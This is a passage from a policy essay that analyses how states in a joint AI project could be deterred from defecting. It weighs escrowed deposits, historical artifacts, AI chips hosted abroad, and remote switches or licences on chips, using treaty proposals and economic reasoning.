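| 0.2 | 545 billion | 400 billion |
| 0.1 | 2,000 billion | 800 billion |
| 0.05 | None is large enough | 1,600 billion |

In the middle column, the deposit becomes useless once f falls below 0.0625. The state then cares so little about money after leaving that an 80 per cent chance of losing the deposit seems no worse than a 5 per cent chance of losing it while loyal. Even at 0.1, the state would need to post 2,000 billion, but in the earlier example, with a total carrying cost of 3 per cent, it would accept no more than 1,250 billion.

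The last column assumes that AI makes loyal members as rich as the defector, so they also worry less about errors. A joint project would probably be closer to this case, because its members would share in the growth. A large enough deposit would then always work in principle, but at f = 0.05 it would have to be twenty times the original size.

The faster the economy grows, the further f falls. If a sum matters to a government in proportion to its share of national income, growth of 3.5 per cent a year would reduce f to 0.71 after ten years. Economists expected that rate if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. By the formula above, the smallest sufficient deposit would then rise from 80 to 116 billion. It would be 232 billion at 10 per cent growth and about 7,500 billion at 30 per cent. Greater wealth would therefore be a modest problem on most economists' forecasts, but explosive growth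 would make the deposit unworkable.

Wealth may also change how much a state wants what it could gain by leaving. If an outside power offered a fixed 60 billion for the model, both the offer and the deposit would matter less to a richer state. If all the members were equally rich, a deposit of 80 billion would still deter a sale. But a one-year lead is worth more to a larger economy, and a government may want military dominance however rich it is. A fixed deposit would not keep up with these gains.

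### When a government's aims change

The members negotiate with one government and may later have to deal with another. Even the same leaders might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, p is the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before the AI arrives, and V_B is what the rival would lose if the United States dominated it. The rival waits only if

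p ≤ c / V_B

If the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being dominated, it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10 per cent.

This condition assumes that the aggressive government would break the promise. But in the same model, a deposit at least as large as V_D would deter that government too, so the change would do no harm. The danger is a government that wants more than the members allowed for when they set the deposit. In the earlier middle scenario, leaving was worth about $1 trillion to a president who wanted only economic gains, and about $6 trillion to one who also hoped for a decisive military advantage. To be safe, the members would have to set the deposit high enough to deter the most aggressive president they thought plausible.

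A smaller deposit could still make the project worth joining. Suppose the Netherlands would gain $50 billion if the project held together and lose $150 billion if the United States left. It should join if it thinks the chance of an American departure is below 25 per cent. A deposit that reduced this chance from 40 to 20 per cent would be enough, even if it wouldn't stop every president from leaving.

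Patell and Guest are more hopeful about restraint for a similar reason. Rivals don't know whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, or whether the United States will get one and use it to threaten their survival. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary. A commitment that would fail in the worst case might therefore reassure them enough to prevent a war.

### When to return the deposit

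If the treaty returned the deposit on a fixed date, a state could wait until then, collect its money and leave the next day. Patell and Guest suggest holding the deposit until some time after AI reaches a particular level of development. This would give other countries time to negotiate new arrangements or improve their own AI.

Members of a joint project could apply such a rule more easily than outside rivals could, because they would be training the models together. They would still have to agree on a test, and a member that wanted its money back would prefer an easy one and might encourage the project's engineers to rush to meet it.

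Each new model would also create a new reason to leave. If the waiting period restarted with each one, members might not get their deposits back until the project closed, or perhaps several years after that. The limit of 1,250 billion assumes that the carrying cost is 3 per cent in total. If it is 3 per cent a year, and the 100 billion gain from membership is spread over ten years, the limit is only 286 billion. Holding the deposit for another five years would reduce the limit to 200 billion.

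### Taking the deposit back by force

An aggressive state could use its new weapons to recover what it had forfeited. Patell and Guest point out that the custodian might be able to destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival. The aggressor would then have to strike the custodian and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

A state can leave a joint project without attacking anyone. If it then raided a vault in a neutral country to recover its deposit, the raid would be an act of war, and other countries might treat it as one. But the state could also use quieter methods, such as hacking the custodian's computers or threatening to ruin the custodian's economy.

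The prospect of recovering a deposit makes it a weaker deterrent, even if nobody attempts the recovery. Suppose a defector has an 80 per cent chance of forfeiting its deposit and, if it does, an even chance of getting it back. In the formula, q falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the smallest sufficient deposit rises from 80 to 171 billion.

A custodian that feared an attack would want to act quickly, but the tribunal described earlier might take three months to decide. Suppose a one-day procedure doubled the chance of wrongful forfeiture to 10 per cent. With f at 0.2, the state would have to post at least 1,000 billion but would accept no more than 769 billion, so no deposit would work. Under the slower procedure, any deposit between 545 and 1,250 billion would have worked.

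The tribunal could instead order the custodian to move the deposit somewhere safer while it considered the case. Custodians can easily transfer foreign bonds by changing electronic records, but moving the American gold reserve would be much harder because it weighs about 8,100 tonnes.

### Deposits that grow with the economy

In a footnote, Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow could rise as the American economy grew. If the treaty set the deposit at 4.4 per cent of GDP, as in the middle scenario, the United States would first deposit $1,427 billion. It would add $143 billion after a year of 10 per cent growth, or $428 billion after a year of 30 per cent growth. The deposit would then keep up with gains that grow with the economy, such as the value of a lead, but not with a sudden chance of military dominance.

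The largest payments would come due just as the state was becoming strong enough to refuse them. Treating a missed payment as a breach wouldn't help much, since a state planning to leave would already expect to lose its deposit.

The members could avoid some of these payments by choosing assets that become more valuable when AI succeeds. The custodian might hold shares in companies that make AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines, and reinvest the dividends. If AI disappointed, the shares would fall, but members would also be less tempted to leave. Gold would not track the temptation to leave in this way, since its price could fall after a breakthrough.

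If the United States left the project and stopped buying Dutch machines or Korean memory, it would reduce the value of the shares it was forfeiting. Shares in American companies would be no better, because the American government could block their dividends or take the companies over. A broad fund of companies outside the United States would be safer, though its value would track the AI industry less closely. The custodian would also end up owning much of its neighbours' industry, so the treaty would have to bar it from voting its shares.

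### Things AI can't make abundant

In their footnote, Patell and Guest also suggest depositing something that would stay scarce, such as prized historical artifacts. AI might help someone make a perfect copy of the Declaration of Independence, but it couldn't produce another original. A richer country might value the original even more.

Artifacts seem unlikely to secure a promise worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The most expensive painting ever auctioned, *Salvator Mundi*, sold for $450 million in 2017. The United States would need more than 3,000 paintings at that price to cover the middle scenario. A founding document could be worth far more to Americans than any buyer would pay, but the other members couldn't measure that value and might overestimate it, as King Stephen did with his hostage.

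Artifacts would have one political advantage over bonds, because voters would be more likely to notice their loss. Voters might barely notice a loss of interest income, but even a president with only a year left in office would find it hard to explain why the Declaration of Independence was on permanent display in another country.

The custodian would have little use for the artifacts and so little reason to invent a breach, although it could demand a ransom for them. The artifacts would be easier to hide than a trillion dollars of gold, but soldiers who found them could carry them away in a few trucks. A fire could also destroy something irreplaceable that belonged to a country that had kept its promise.

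### AI chips in another country

Patell and Guest's most practical idea is to keep many AI chips in a country over which their owner has little control. The owner would use them remotely to train and run models, much as companies use cloud services. If the owner broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay there indefinitely, because the owner would lose little while it kept its word.

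Scher and colleagues mention a similar option in the notes to their draft agreement on superintelligence. Members would move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The draft itself instead requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. The clause is meant to remove the state's capability as well as punish it, but someone would have to force a powerful state to comply.

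Chips could become more valuable to their owner after a breakthrough. A departing state would need them to run the model, and it might struggle to replace them if its former partners made the memory and the chipmaking machines. In that case f would be greater than 1. If the chips were worth twice their price to a defector, the smallest sufficient deposit in the earlier example would fall from 80 billion to 39 billion.

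Even so, in the middle scenario, where leaving is worth $1,070 billion, the United States would have to keep about $690 billion of chips abroad as a deposit if f is 2. That is more than four fifths of what companies now spend in a year on data centres and their computers. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, it would buy about 22 million chips, which would draw roughly 15 gigawatts, not counting cooling.

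Most of these chips would belong to companies, which would have a strong reason to lobby their government against leaving the project. If the deposit were public gold, nobody would have the same reason. The companies would also want the government to guarantee compensation, and they would have less reason to object if it did.

The owner would have to keep replacing the deposited chips, which typically last only a few years according to Scher and colleagues. If it stopped sending new chips abroad and began building large data centres at home, the other members would have early warning and time to ask why. The treaty could require each member to keep a fixed share of its computing power abroad, so that the deposit grew with its AI industry.

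#### Dangers for the owner

The United States is already debating how much AI infrastructure it can safely put abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that spies could steal model weights, that local laws could force companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that a host could use the data centres as leverage in a dispute. These are all reasons for the owner to keep its chips at home, but the host's leverage is also what would make the chips useful as a deposit. The treaty would have to let the host use that leverage after a breach and prevent it from doing so at any other time.

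An outsider could also destroy the deposit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, causing structural damage, power cuts and flooding from the fire-suppression systems. Iran's state media said its forces had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. If this danger raised the total carrying cost from 3 to 5 per cent, the largest deposit a state would accept in the earlier example would fall from 1,250 to 1,000 billion.

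#### Dangers for the host

Using chips as the deposit would violate Williamson's rule that a hostage should be of little use to its holder. A host that seized a few million chips could start its own AI programme, so it would have a strong motive to find that the depositor had breached the agreement.

Better hardware could reduce a host's motive to seize chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that disable chips removed from their expected configuration. It also describes data centres that encrypt everything they send out with keys from two governments, so that neither can read it alone. A host that seized chips with these protections would gain very little, while the owner would still lose them. But no existing system is known to keep a state's computations fully secret while letting it prove exactly what it has run,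 though Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close.

Soldiers would find it much harder to recover millions of working chips than a few paintings. The host could disable a large cluster by damaging its cooling, transformers or generators before the soldiers arrived, though fear of angering a much stronger country might make it hesitate. Dividing the chips among several hosts would help, because no government would have to stand up to the owner alone, and none could seize the whole deposit.

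#### Which chips to put at risk

A state is unlikely to pledge the chips its armed forces depend on. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states that care mainly about each other's AI development could train new models only in large data centres at known locations, and run finished models in smaller, hidden ones. A state that began to leave would put its AI development at risk but keep most of its ability to defend itself. Its rivals would then have less to gain from striking first.

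This works only if running a finished model can't shift the balance of power much. Brookings counts computing used to run models for research as part of frontier development. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, a government could make a lot of progress with the chips it had kept for "ordinary use".

The project could also reduce the temptation to leave by choosing where to build. Harack and colleagues point out that a party that leaves an agreement may be able to seize whatever is on its territory, so the location of the data centres is a form of enforcement. Under Forethought's plan, half of them would be in the United States. If only a fifth were there, the United States would have less to seize, and nobody would have to post anything extra.

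Spreading the sites out might have fewer drawbacks than it seems. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. This assumption is pessimistic for inspectors, because it makes secret training easier, but if it holds, it would help a joint project avoid concentrating its chips in one country. Brookings notes that some countries offer abundant energy, fast permits and large subsidies, while opposition to data centres is growing in parts of the United States. Each new host would still need strong security, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy of the weights.

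### Switches and licences for chips at home

Scher and colleagues also mention ways to put chips at risk without moving them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could have a lock that required regular approval from several governments for the chip to keep running.

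A licence would probably restrain a powerful state better than a switch, because the state could defeat a switch just by blocking the shutdown order, but to defeat a licence it would have to forge its partners' approval or remove the locks from millions of chips. However, a licence gives the partners more power over a loyal member, because they could stop the AI systems in its hospitals and banks by failing to renew it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing locks secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years. Older chips would lack these locks unless engineers could add them later.

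Patell and Guest consider a system that would automatically lock or destroy valuable assets, such as data centres, when it received credible evidence of a breach, without waiting for a human decision. The nearest precedent they find is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto the continued suspension, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

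If the penalty were automatic, a powerful state would have no official to threaten, but its rivals might be able to trigger it with false evidence. If the treaty let someone cancel the penalty, the powerful state could pressure that person instead. Locking the chips for a year would do less damage after a mistake than destroying them, but it would also deter less.

All these arrangements depend on the state still needing its pledged chips. Today it couldn't easily replace them, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. If AI helped the United States build the whole supply chain at home, the country could leave the project, forfeit every chip it had pledged and make replacements.
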